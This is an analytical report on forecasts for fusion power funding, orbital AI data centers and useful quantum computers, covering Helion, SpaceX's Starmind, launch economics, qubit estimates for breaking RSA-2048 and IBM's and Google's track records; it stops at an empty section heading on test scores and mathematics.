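Investors are funding fusion before its physics problems are solved. The Fusion Industry Association counted $4.48 billion of private investment in 2025, up 69% from the year before, and Realtid attributes the rise to data centers' need for electricity and to worries about energy security. PitchBook, a data company, counted only $3.3 billion for 2025, but $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, which would come to about $5.7 billion over a full year. Because the two counts for 2025 differ by more than $1 billion, comparing the association's 2025 figure with PitchBook's 2026 figure would wrongly suggest that investment had stalled.

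Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, triple the previous one. A partner at Lux Capital, one of the investors, said that power capacity was becoming "central to AI and industrial competitiveness". Neuhauser found that some specialist energy investors doubt that Helion's approach can work. A week after his article appeared, the round grew to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Neuhauser puts the total that Helion has raised at $1.5 billion, while UA.News gives more than $3.2 billion. The difference is about $1.7 billion, the amount that investors promised in 2021 if Helion met its milestones, so the larger figure may include money that Helion has yet to earn.

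The 2021 round brought modest technical progress by paying for the completion of Polaris, which reached a higher temperature than Helion's earlier machines and ran on a fuel that only government projects had used before. The money has not visibly sped up the schedule. Five years after that round, Helion has not shown net electricity, and Orion's date for full power has moved later. AI demand also can't explain why Helion's dates are so early, since a 2015 report already projected that it would be building a 50 MW pilot plant by 2019.

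Demand seems to have changed how much an early date is worth. Microsoft's contract gave Helion a customer and a target year to show investors. In October 2026 the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million to develop better power electronics, in return for a non-voting stake, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Kirtley said the results would not be ready in time for Orion, and that Helion expected to use them in later plants.

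## Data centers in orbit

Several companies want to run AI computers on satellites, where the sun can power them almost continuously. SpaceX is planning a network called Starmind, whose orbit would keep each satellite in sunlight 98% of the time, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. Each satellite would carry about one server rack of Nvidia chips and shed its heat through large radiators. Lasers would send the results to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which would relay them to Earth.

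Demand for computing is the main reason companies give for building in orbit. SpaceX argued in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock market listing, that data centers were outgrowing the power supply. US electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year over the next two years. Solar panels also produce more in space. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Notes on Space GPUs* that panels average about 25% of their peak output on the ground and nearly 100% in orbit, where sunlight is also about 40% stronger. Together these make a panel about 5.6 times (1.4 × 4) as productive in orbit, consistent with SpaceX's figure of more than five.

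A satellite needs no grid connection and no building permit from a county that may oppose it. It does need a license, but the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) granted SpaceX's in about ten months. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, also said orbital data centers would "help meet the demand here on Earth", according to BolNews' *Nvidia unveils space-based AI data center, new open-weight models*. He was talking about inference, which means running finished models, not training new ones.

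### Heat, radiation and repairs

In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel that radiates from both faces sheds, per square meter,

P = 2εσT⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power), and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good coating. In early November 2026 Musk said that an aluminum radiator in space can shed 1,300 watts per square meter, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX до 2028 року може мати на орбіті дата-центри для ШІ* (2026). The formula gives that result at about 63 °C, a reasonable temperature for a liquid loop that cools chips. (If only one face radiated, the panel would have to be at about 126 °C, hotter than the chips can run.)

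Engadget puts each satellite's radiator area at 1,700 square feet (158 square meters). At Musk's figure, the radiators would shed about 205 kilowatts, close to the 210 kilowatts the solar panels are meant to generate. The design therefore works in theory, but with little margin, because radiators also absorb some heat from the sun and the Earth.

However, nobody has built anything like it. The International Space Station sheds tens of kilowatts of heat, according to R&D World's *Musk says the cheapest place to put AI is space*. Dylan Taylor, whose company Voyager Technologies is developing its own orbital computers, called a two-year timeline aggressive because engineers have not solved the cooling problem. Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed in March 2026 that "we have to figure out how to cool these systems", according to ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers*.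 By December, Nvidia had a design in which liquid loops feed fold-out radiators.

Radiation looks less serious than many people assumed. Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam and found that the memory, its most sensitive part, began to malfunction at a dose of about 2,000 rads, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines 'Project Suncatcher', a space-based AI data centre plan*. Google expects a shielded chip to absorb only about 750 rads during five years in orbit. Single particles can still flip bits, which could corrupt a long training run. Training also needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips, and matching a 1 GW data center on the ground would take about 10,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026). Inference is easier because one satellite can answer a request on its own.

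SpaceX doesn't plan to repair processors in orbit. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, it had a failure about every three hours, Patel notes. At that rate, a satellite with 72 chips would have a failure roughly every four weeks. If each failure permanently disabled a chip, about 40% of the chips would still work after five years. The real loss should be smaller, because a restart fixes many failures and because SpaceX intends to run the chips on the ground until the weak ones have failed. Musk told Patel that the chips that survive this are "quite reliable", but that is hard to assess without a failure rate.

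### Three milestones and their dates

Public forecasts for orbital data centers range from 2027 to the 2040s, partly because they cover different events. The table separates forecasts for the first satellite, large deployment, and the point at which computing costs less in orbit than on Earth.

| Milestone | Who | When | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Musk | Jul 2026 | Within the next year |
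| First satellite | Musk | Aug 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| First satellite | Nvidia | Dec 1, 2026 | First racks launched in 2027 |
| Large deployment | SpaceX's prospectus | by Jun 2026 | Deployment begins "as early as 2028" |
| Large deployment | Musk | early Nov 2026 | More computing added each month in orbit than on Earth by about the end of 2028 |
| Large deployment | Nvidia | Dec 1, 2026 | Multiple gigawatts by the 2030s |
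| Large deployment | Karen Howard, US Government Accountability Office | Nov 2026 | Mid-2030s |
| Lower cost | Musk | Nov 2025 | "Not more than five years from now" |
| Lower cost | Musk | Feb 2026 | "By far the cheapest" within 30 to 36 months |
| Lower cost | Google | Nov 2025 | Mid-2030s, if launch prices fall far enough |
| Lower cost | Jeff Bezos | by Jun 2026 | Up to 20 years away |
| Lower cost | Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | Nov 2026 | "Highly unlikely" in the next decade or two |

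*Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports the views of Howard and Garman. Howard was talking about installations big enough to replace large data centers on the ground. Garman doubted that orbital ones would be economical or practical, citing "relatively infrequent and expensive" rocket launches. The wording of Musk's November claim comes from a Russian news report, *Вычислительные мощности в орбитальных дата-центрах будут расти быстрее мощности наземных ЦОД* (2026). Musk added that orbit would pull far ahead in 2029.

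Two other companies have given opinions on orbital data centers, but no dates. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites, according to The Next Web. Its application described them as a complement to data centers on the ground. OpenAI's Sam Altman has questioned whether Starmind could supply a meaningful amount of computing, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026).

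Most of these people have a financial stake in the question. Garman's employer, Amazon, rents out data centers on the ground and is building a rival to Starlink. Altman competes with Musk and has committed to many gigawatts of computing capacity on Earth. Nvidia benefits wherever its chips are installed. Of the people in the table, Howard has the least at stake, and her date falls between Musk's and Garman's.

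Musk's forecast of when data centers in orbit will cost less than those on the ground moved nearly two years earlier in about three months. At a US–Saudi summit in November 2025, he allowed up to five years, or until November 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*. About three months later he told Patel 30 to 36 months, which ends in February 2029 at the latest. A technical reason for the change is hard to find, since Starship, the reusable rocket the plan depends on, made no flights between October 2025 and May 2026. SpaceX's business did change, as the company bought xAI and prepared to sell shares to the public.

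SpaceX was far more careful in its prospectus. It wrote that orbital data centers could "eventually" cost less than those on Earth, and warned that the timeline for its goal of launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Lawyers write prospectuses to protect a company from lawsuits, so the caution doesn't prove that SpaceX's engineers doubt Musk's dates. Still, investors got two quite different forecasts from the interviews and the prospectus within four months.

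### What has flown, and what is due in 2027

By a loose definition, the startup Starcloud has already reached the first milestone. In late 2025 it launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip and ran the chip successfully in orbit. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told IEEE Spectrum before the launch that the chip was about 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor yet operated in space.

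Google followed on October 1, 2026 by launching the first satellite of Project Suncatcher, its program on computing in orbit. The satellite carries four Google AI chips and has solar panels rated at about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. Google has made contact with it and reports that it is working as expected. The company planned to spend several weeks measuring how the chips cope with radiation and temperature. Google calls Suncatcher a research project, not a data center, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the launch showed "how far there is to go".

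Google plans to launch two more satellites in early 2027 to test the laser links between them, according to Semana's *La apuesta de Google por llevar la inteligencia artificial al espacio* (2026). The eventual design is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer.

SpaceX's first satellite, AI1, would have about 175 times the power of Google's. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia presented the satellite's computer, Kyber Galaxy, a version of Nvidia's current top server rack with 72 AI processors. It is a third the size of the Earth version and weighs about 500 kilograms, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026). Nvidia added its usual caveat that products may change or arrive late.

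SpaceX's date for AI1 has already slipped within 2027. In July, BASENOR's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a weak source because it is a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gave early 2027 for the prototypes. In August, Musk promised the fourth quarter, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Another three-month delay would push the launch into 2028.

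Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of orbital data centers launching by the end of 2027 at 17%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Kyber Galaxy* (2026). The odds depend on what counts as a data center. Starcloud's and Google's satellites evidently don't count, since the question is still open. If AI1 does count and flies on time, the bettors' forecast will get a Brier score of 1.38, which is poor. Otherwise it will score 0.06. The 17% estimate seems too low for a company with its own rockets, a license and a chip supplier, although Musk's dates for driverless cars slipped by years.

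### How many satellites make a gigawatt

The number of satellites needed depends on how much computing each one can power, and SpaceX has raised that figure twice since it presented the design in June 2026. In August, Engadget reported an average of up to 175 kilowatts per satellite. The table shows how many satellites it would take at each figure to add 10 GW a year, the amount Musk hopes to add on the ground in 2027.

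| Average power per satellite | Satellites for 10 GW | Capacity of 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June) | 83,000 | 12 GW |
| 160 kW (July) | 62,500 | 16 GW |
| 175 kW (August) | 57,000 | 17.5 GW |

SpaceX launched its 10,000th Starlink satellite in March 2026, almost seven years after the first ones. Adding 10 GW a year would mean launching nearly six times that total every year, even at the latest figure for power per satellite. SpaceX's June design delivers about 70 kilowatts per metric ton, so 10 GW of satellites would weigh roughly 140,000 tons. SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in its entire history up to March 2026.

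BASENOR reports that one Starship could carry 30 to 50 of the satellites, so 10 GW would require about 1,100 to 1,900 launches a year.

| Goal | Launches a year |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's record, set in 2025 | 165 |
| Supplying a tenth of projected AI demand in 2030 | at least 700 |
| Adding 10 GW a year | 1,100–1,900 |
| Adding 100 GW a year | about 6,700 to 10,000 |
| Musk's target for 2030 | nearly 11,000 |

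The estimate of 700 Starship-sized launches comes from a report by the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, an international climate conference, as described by Giella. Those launches would carry 21,000 to 35,000 satellites, or about 4 to 6 GW, each year. Much of that capacity would replace existing satellites, because the forum was estimating the cost of maintaining a fleet. The forum expects the technology to be ready within a few years, but wants companies to delay large deployments until governments have assessed the risks of collisions, falling debris and a brighter night sky.

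The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that launching 100 GW of data centers a year would take 6,667 flights, while Patel estimated about 10,000. Both estimates assume a million tons of cargo and differ only because Morningstar assumes each rocket carries 150 tons and Patel assumes 100. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tons.

Musk's claim about the end of 2028 can be tested the same way. Nearly 6 GW of data center capacity came online in 2025. If companies were still adding only that much a year on the ground, the capacity added in orbit would overtake it at about 0.5 GW a month, which would take about 2,900 satellites and 57 to 95 Starship launches a month. But construction on the ground is growing fast. Rystad's forecast for the United States alone works out to 3 GW a month. Matching that would take 17,000 satellites and 340 to 570 launches a month, two to three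 and a half times as many launches as SpaceX made in all of 2025. Even if Rystad's forecast is far too high, SpaceX would have to reach the required launch rate about a year after launching its first data center satellite.

Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, expects about 10,000 Starmind racks with a total of 5 GW in orbit by 2028, Mediasat reports. These numbers are inconsistent because they imply 500 kilowatts per rack, more than the peak of 350 to 400 kilowatts that Pu expects from the next generation of satellites. At 175 kilowatts each, 10,000 satellites would supply 1.75 GW. That would still be remarkable for the first full year, but it is less than SpaceX aims to have running on the ground at the end of 2026.

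### The license

On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million Starmind satellites. According to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026), the license requires SpaceX to put the first satellite into operation by November 2033, 100,000 into orbit by November 2035, half a million by November 2038, and the rest by November 2040.

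The deadlines are generous at first but become very demanding. The first comes about six years after Musk's own date. The 100,000 satellites due by 2035 would supply 12 to 17.5 GW, at most a little over half of the 30 GW that OpenAI alone plans to have by 2030. Between 2035 and 2038, SpaceX would have to add 400,000 satellites, or about 133,000 a year. If satellites last five years, the period for which Google tested its chips, SpaceX would also have to replace 20,000 a year to maintain the first 100,000.

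These are permit conditions, not an FCC forecast, but they show how regulators now treat the subject. According to Mathur's *Data centres in space*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr justified the decision by calling data centers "essential to sustaining America's leadership" in advanced AI. The FCC was still reviewing the other applications for orbital data centers. Demand for computing has probably shortened the wait for a license, but the license was never likely to be the slowest step.

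### SpaceX's launch record

Amazon's satellite division told the FCC that launching a million satellites could take centuries. At the Starlink program's average pace, it would indeed take nearly 700 years. Carr rejected the objection and defended SpaceX's launch pace. In SpaceX's favor, its launch rate has kept rising, from 25 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025, or about 46% a year.

SpaceX's other achievements support this argument. It landed a rocket booster in 2015 and has since reused one 34 times. Earlier plans for satellite internet had failed because launches cost too much, but within three years of its first Starlink launch SpaceX had the largest network in low orbit, which now has just over 11,000 satellites. Since 2023 it has carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide each year. People who called the company's satellite plans impossible were wrong, which is a good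 reason to discount Amazon's "centuries". This record is less useful for choosing between 2028 and 2035. SpaceX's prospectus mentions feats that "many deemed impossible" without naming the doubters or their dates, so nobody can measure by how much the company beat them.

If SpaceX kept increasing its launches by 46% a year, it would make about 510 launches in 2028, pass the climate forum's figure of 700 in 2029, and have enough launches for 10 GW a year in 2031 or 2032. That last date is three or four years later than Musk's forecast and a little earlier than Howard's. Musk's target of nearly 11,000 launches in 2030 would require launches to more than double every year.

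The extrapolation assumes that Starship can take over from Falcon 9, the rocket that made all 165 flights in 2025, without interrupting the growth. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX intends to phase out Falcon 9. Starship had made 12 test flights by the time of the prospectus, and SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. The whole plan depends on reusing the upper stage as well as the booster, which nobody has yet done routinely. However, each Starship carries several times as much as a Falcon 9, so the same number of launches would lift much more.

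### Cheaper than on Earth

Patel, who raised the cost problem with Musk, estimates that energy makes up only about 15% of the cost of owning and running a data center, and chips about 70%. Moving to orbit saves on energy but still requires the chips. If electricity were free and orbit added no other costs, the total cost would fall from 100 to 85. But if the chips also did 15% less work over their lives because some failed and nobody could replace them, the cost per unit of computing would be 85/0.85 = 100, the same as on the ground.

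Launching the satellites also adds to the cost. At 70 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 14,300 tons. The table uses a Starship load of 100 tons.

| Launch price | Price per kilogram | Cost to launch 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 today | about $2,500 | $36 billion |
| Starship at $100 million a flight, an estimate for the test flights | $1,000 | $14 billion |
| Starship at $20 million a flight | $200 | $2.9 billion |
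| Starship at $10 million a flight, Musk's target | $100 | $1.4 billion |

A data center building on the ground, without a power plant, costs about $10 billion per gigawatt. At Falcon 9 prices, putting data centers in orbit is far too expensive. At $200 per kilogram, the price Google considers necessary and expects by the mid-2030s, launch would cost much less than the building, leaving some money for the solar panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite. Whether orbit is cheaper then depends on what those cost, how long the chips last, and whether Starship comes close to Musk's price.

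Musk's better argument is that orbit could get chips running sooner. Customers pay $30 billion or more a year to rent a gigawatt of computing, so leaving chips in a warehouse for six months waiting for electricity loses about as much revenue as launching them would cost at $1,000 per kilogram. An operator could therefore rationally deploy satellites that cost more than a data center on Earth, as long as the power shortage lasts. Large deployments might then come before orbit is cheaper than Earth. The climate forum also expects some companies to accept losses to gain experience.

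The argument for orbital data centers fails if chips are scarcer than electricity, because each rack sent into orbit would then mean one fewer on the ground, where technicians could repair it. SemiAnalysis expects such a chip shortage, and SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it would need "significantly more" chips than it can currently get. Terafab, its planned chip factory, is unlikely to help before 2029. Bill Ray, an analyst at Gartner, has called orbital data centers a "bubble" and said companies are "wasting money" on them.

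SpaceX is arranging $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips. Musk's lenders have asked for protection in case he sends the chips that secure their loans into space, according to a Financial Times report relayed by BolNews.

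## Useful quantum computers

Quantum computers would do little to ease the shortage of computing power that makes AI companies want data centers in orbit. They suit a narrow set of problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking certain codes, and the consulting firm Bain (2025) estimates that they are at least 10 to 15 years from being stable enough to replace the chips that train and run AI models. Forecasters have moved their dates for quantum computers anyway, so the field is a good place to look for causes of changed forecasts besides demand for AI computing.

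### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can hold a combination of the two, and a quantum algorithm manipulates many qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. Heat and stray signals easily disturb qubits. Sam Stanwyck, who runs quantum products at Nvidia, puts the error rate of leading machines at about one in a thousand operations, according to BetaKit. At that rate, a program of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a program of 10,000 has less than one chance in 20,000.

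Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. A conventional computer, called the decoder, uses repeated measurements to work out which errors have occurred. If the physical qubits are good enough, larger blocks make fewer errors. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip met that condition, with a logical error rate of 1.43 in a thousand, according to Futurum's *IBM Links Modular Cryogenic Systems. Is the Fridge Quantum's Real Bottleneck?*. In Google's type of code, a block of size d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Willow's largest block had d = 7, and each increase of d by 2 divided the error rate by about 2.14. At that rate, reaching one error in a billion would take d = 45, or about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. If better hardware raised the factor from 2.14 to 10, fewer than 900 would be enough.

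### What counts as useful

DARPA, the US military's research agency, counts a quantum computer as useful when the value of its computations exceeds its cost. Experts at Nvidia's 2026 developer conference thought that possible by 2033, according to TechTarget's *Experts predict quantum utility by 2033* (2026). One of them, the MIT physicist William Oliver, said most people who ask about quantum computers have in mind an "endgame" machine for heavy scientific computing. "Whether that's 10 years or 30 years, nobody knows", he said. By a much looser standard, quantum computers are already useful, because companies pay IBM for training and for time on its machines.

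"Quantum advantage" is a weaker claim than any of these. It means a quantum computer has solved some problem better than any conventional computer can, even if the answer has no practical use.

### Huang's twenty years

On January 7, 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told analysts that 15 years for "very useful quantum computers" would be on the early side and 30 on the late side. If you picked 20, he said, "a whole bunch of us would believe it" (Reuters, *Quantum computing stocks take a hit as Nvidia CEO predicts long road*, 2025). He did not specify a task that such computers would perform. Shares in the quantum computing companies IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave fell by 39% to 45% the next day (Buntz, *Mission accomplished*, 2025).

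Huang's reason, as quoted by PC Gamer (2025), was that the machines were five or six orders of magnitude short of the qubits they needed. That is about right for code-breaking, for which the leading estimate at the time was 20 million qubits, 5.3 orders of magnitude more than Willow has. Closing that gap in 20 years would require the number of good qubits in a machine to grow by about 84% a year.

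Ten weeks later Huang invited the industry's executives to a "Quantum Day" at Nvidia's conference and took the estimate back. He said that no chief executive had ever held an event where every guest was invited to explain "why he was wrong", according to NBC Los Angeles (2025). He gave no new date, so his revised view can't be scored as a forecast. Quantum-computing shares fell again, and Dyos (2025), in *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations*, reported that the other executives had been cautious too. One analyst, Richard Windsor, thought Huang's original estimate was right, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he was wrong about quantum computing* (2025).

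Nvidia now sells the conventional computing used alongside quantum processors. In April 2026 it released Ising, a family of AI models that tune qubits and help decode errors. In November, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans to work with IBM and Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory, on modular quantum computers. IonQ will install a processor at Nvidia's quantum research center in 2027, according to Prior (2026). Stanwyck has said that "the era of logical qubits has arrived", but also that the most valuable applications need error rates many orders of magnitude lower. Nvidia can sell chips to quantum laboratories whichever date proves right, so its partnerships are weak evidence of when useful machines will arrive.

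### Ten dates for different machines

The dates below don't contradict each other, because they are for machines meant to do different things. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft dates come from Barchart, which cites CNBC. A "fault-tolerant" machine can keep correcting errors throughout a long calculation.

| Who | Said in | Machine and task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Jan 2025 (since retracted) | "Very useful", no task named | 2040–2055 |
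| Bain | 2025 | Replaces chips for AI training and inference | 2035–2040 at the earliest |
| Peter DeSantis, Amazon | Jun 2026 | Small machine for chemistry and materials | 2031–2033 |
| Oskar Painter, Amazon | by Jun 2026 | Commercial workloads | 2036 or later |
| Google | by Jun 2026 | Practical applications | about 2031 |
| Microsoft | by Jun 2026 | Commercially viable, no task named | 2029 |
| IonQ | Sep 2026 | Fault-tolerant and ready to manufacture | 2028 |
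| Quantinuum | by May 2025 | Fault-tolerant, able to run any quantum program | 2029 |
| IBM | Jun 2025 | Starling: 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | 2029 |
| IBM | Jun 2025 | Blue Jay: 2,000 logical qubits, 1 billion operations | 2033 or later |

DeSantis runs Amazon's AI, chip and quantum work, and Painter is a senior figure in its quantum program. Their dates are at least three years apart, but their views may be closer than that. Frenette (2026), in *Could Commercially Useful Quantum Computers Really Be 5-7 Years Away?*, quotes DeSantis as expecting "commercially useful, small-scale" machines, which could exist for some years before many customers ran commercial workloads on them. Amazon also has a partnership with the startup QuEra that aims for fault-tolerant systems around 2028, and all three dates could be met in turn.

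IBM's forecasts are the easiest to check because they specify the size of the machine. Its Starling computer, with 200 logical qubits, could not break RSA-2048, the encryption standard that forecasters usually use as their benchmark. A widely used 2025 design for breaking it needs about 1,400 logical qubits and billions of operations, so Starling would have a seventh of the qubits and a few percent of the operations. A company could still call Starling useful if chemists found good uses for a machine of that size.

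### Smaller machines for breaking codes

The largest change since 2019 is in the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number with Shor's algorithm, the 1994 method that made quantum computers a threat to encryption. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*. Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, under the same hardware assumptions, including an error rate of 0.1%.

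Most of the reduction came from three techniques that Gidney and others had published in 2023 and 2024. The first works with the remainders of 2,048-bit numbers after division by thousands of small primes, instead of storing the numbers themselves, and keeps only the leading digits of the result. The second stores idle logical qubits more densely. The third needs less space to prepare the special quantum states that the hardest operations use up.

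Two later estimates assume different kinds of hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms that lasers hold and move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by researchers at the French company Alice & Bob, uses superconducting circuits that store photons and strongly resist one of the two main types of error. Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time shows how much of each reduction in qubits comes from running the algorithm for longer.

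| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |

Gidney's 2025 machine is a twentieth the size of the 2019 one, but it would run for up to twenty times as long. That is still a big help, since engineers are struggling with size. The atomic design also takes longer, partly because atoms are slow. Its estimate assumes a millisecond for each round of error correction, against a microsecond in Gidney's. Cain and colleagues have designs for breaking RSA-2048 with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but those would run for years. The 10,000 in their paper's title is for a different kind of encryption,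 based on elliptic curves.

Only the Alice & Bob estimate cuts both size and time by a wide margin, and it makes the generous assumption that the machine's qubits never suffer a "bit-flip", which in practice means going about 100 years without one. The company has achieved 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. But with about one hour between bit-flips, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits, only twice as many. A bigger problem is that nobody has built anything near this size. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Alice & Bob and Oratomic, where Cain and colleagues work, both stand to gain if their own kind of qubit looks promising.

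These estimates can be put into Huang's reasoning. Let N be the number of qubits needed, and suppose that machines grow from Willow's 105 at 84% a year. The wait in years is then

ln(N/105) / ln 1.84.

His middle estimate is 20 years if 20 million qubits are needed, 15 years for 1 million, and 10 years for 45,000. Better theory alone therefore shortens the estimate by 5 to 10 years, even if hardware improves no faster. The calculation is rough because it treats code-breaking as a stand-in for "very useful" and assumes that each new kind of qubit will scale as fast as the old kind, which is doubtful for hardware at such an early stage.

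None of this came from demand for computing power, though AI has begun to help with the theory. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for better circuits and checked the results with separate software. Their circuits need up to 78.6% fewer Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time, than Gidney's 2025 circuits. One version needs 2,433 logical qubits and just under a billion of these gates. That is close to the size of Blue Jay, which was far too small for the full-length 2019 method. AI brought the milestone closer here as a research tool, and would have done so even if no customer had been short of chips.

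### Investment and AI chips

Quantum technology startups raised $12.6 billion in 2025, more than six times as much as the year before, BetaKit reports. In June, IBM (2026) committed over $10 billion to quantum computing over five years. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis assumes for SpaceX, $10 billion would buy 0.2 GW of AI data center capacity.

The extra money has not changed IBM's main date. IBM planned Starling for 2029 in its June 2025 roadmap and kept that date in its August 2026 update. It says the investment is speeding up what comes after Starling.

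Some of the investment in quantum computing probably comes from the AI boom. Frenette, writing for investors, wonders what happens when quantum "becomes the next AI", and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for quantum research with money from the same businesses that sell AI. But this investment reflects demand for the next boom more than demand for computing, and it could vanish quickly if AI shares keep falling.

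The most direct technical link between AI chips and quantum computing is decoding, in which a conventional processor identifies errors before they pile up. Fast AI chips suit this work. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) describes a fault-tolerant calculation, reported by Quantinuum in December 2026, in which Nvidia chips decoded errors while the company's Helios machine ran. IonQ and IBM have managed without AI chips. IonQ's decoder runs on a single ordinary processor and adds as little as 0.02% to the running time in tests that simulated up to 408 logical qubits. IBM's runs on a reprogrammable AMD chip and takes under 480 nanoseconds, according to Tom's Hardware. AI chips are convenient for quantum computing, but there is little sign so far that a lack of them was delaying it.

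Demand for AI computing explains very little of the shift in forecast dates for useful quantum computers. It may have brought in some investors, and it gave Nvidia the money and tools to take part in quantum computing. The falling estimates of how many qubits are needed and the improvements in error correction are due much more to physicists and mathematicians.

### IBM's and Google's records

IBM has published dated targets for long enough to score them. The table counts a target as met if IBM had delivered, by the end of the target year, what it described.

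| Set in | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Up to 100 qubits by 2026 | Met about five years early |
| 2020 | Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023 | All three met |
| 2022 | Over 4,000 qubits in 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | Two new chips, Loon and Nighthawk, in 2025 | Both met |
| By 2025 | Fast error decoder in 2026 | Met a year early |
| 2025 | 7,500 operations in one program by the end of 2026 | Met in September |
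| 2025 | Quantum advantage in 2026 | Disputed |
| 2025 | Kookaburra chip in 2026 | Due by December 31 |

IBM's ten targets that have come due get a Brier score of 0.4 if each is treated as a certain prediction and the disputed one is counted as a failure. Musk's driverless-car predictions scored 1.82 under the same rules. The comparison somewhat favors IBM, because IBM sets targets for parts it controls and announces its own successes, while Musk's critics compiled the list of his predictions.

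Meeting a target has not always meant much, either. IBM reached 1,121 qubits on one chip in 2023, but the processors it now offers customers have 120 to 156, according to IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing*. The company found that fewer, better qubits ran longer programs. In November, it announced plans to link two chips into a 1,040-qubit system in 2027, which would still have fewer qubits than the 2023 chip.

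Whether IBM has achieved quantum advantage depends on how the goal is worded. IBM announced in July 2026 that it had done so with the University of Chicago, in an experiment that took about 16 minutes of processor time. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) notes that the experiment kept only 2,051 of about 3.5 million runs and discarded the rest because of detected errors. Leading classical methods can't reproduce the result, but better ones might, and the public tracker that IBM helped to set up still lists it as a candidate. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025) described IBM's promise as a machine that could solve a problem better than all classical methods, and by that wording IBM has a good case. Tom's Hardware's *IBM is building a large-scale quantum computer*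 (2025) described the goal as beating classical computers in practical applications, which none of the July experiments did.

Kookaburra matters more for Starling because it should be the first IBM chip to combine a protected quantum memory with a unit that computes on the stored data. Xataka expected IBM to present it at the company's mid-November conference (*IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*), but IBM's main announcement there was about Nighthawk. A delay of a few months would not by itself make IBM miss the 2029 date, though IBM must also deliver another new design, Cockatoo, in 2027 before it can deliver Starling.

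Google's record is harder to score because it has named fewer milestones. In 2017 its quantum team hoped to outperform conventional supercomputers by the end of that year. It claimed success in October 2019, nearly two years late, and IBM replied that a supercomputer could do the same calculation in two and a half days, not the 10,000 years Google had estimated. Also in 2017, members of the team wrote in *Nature* that early commercial uses could arrive within five years. Nine years later, Google still estimates that practical applications are around five years away, although it now has far better evidence, including Willow's error correction.

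## Test scores and mathematics: forecasts that came too late

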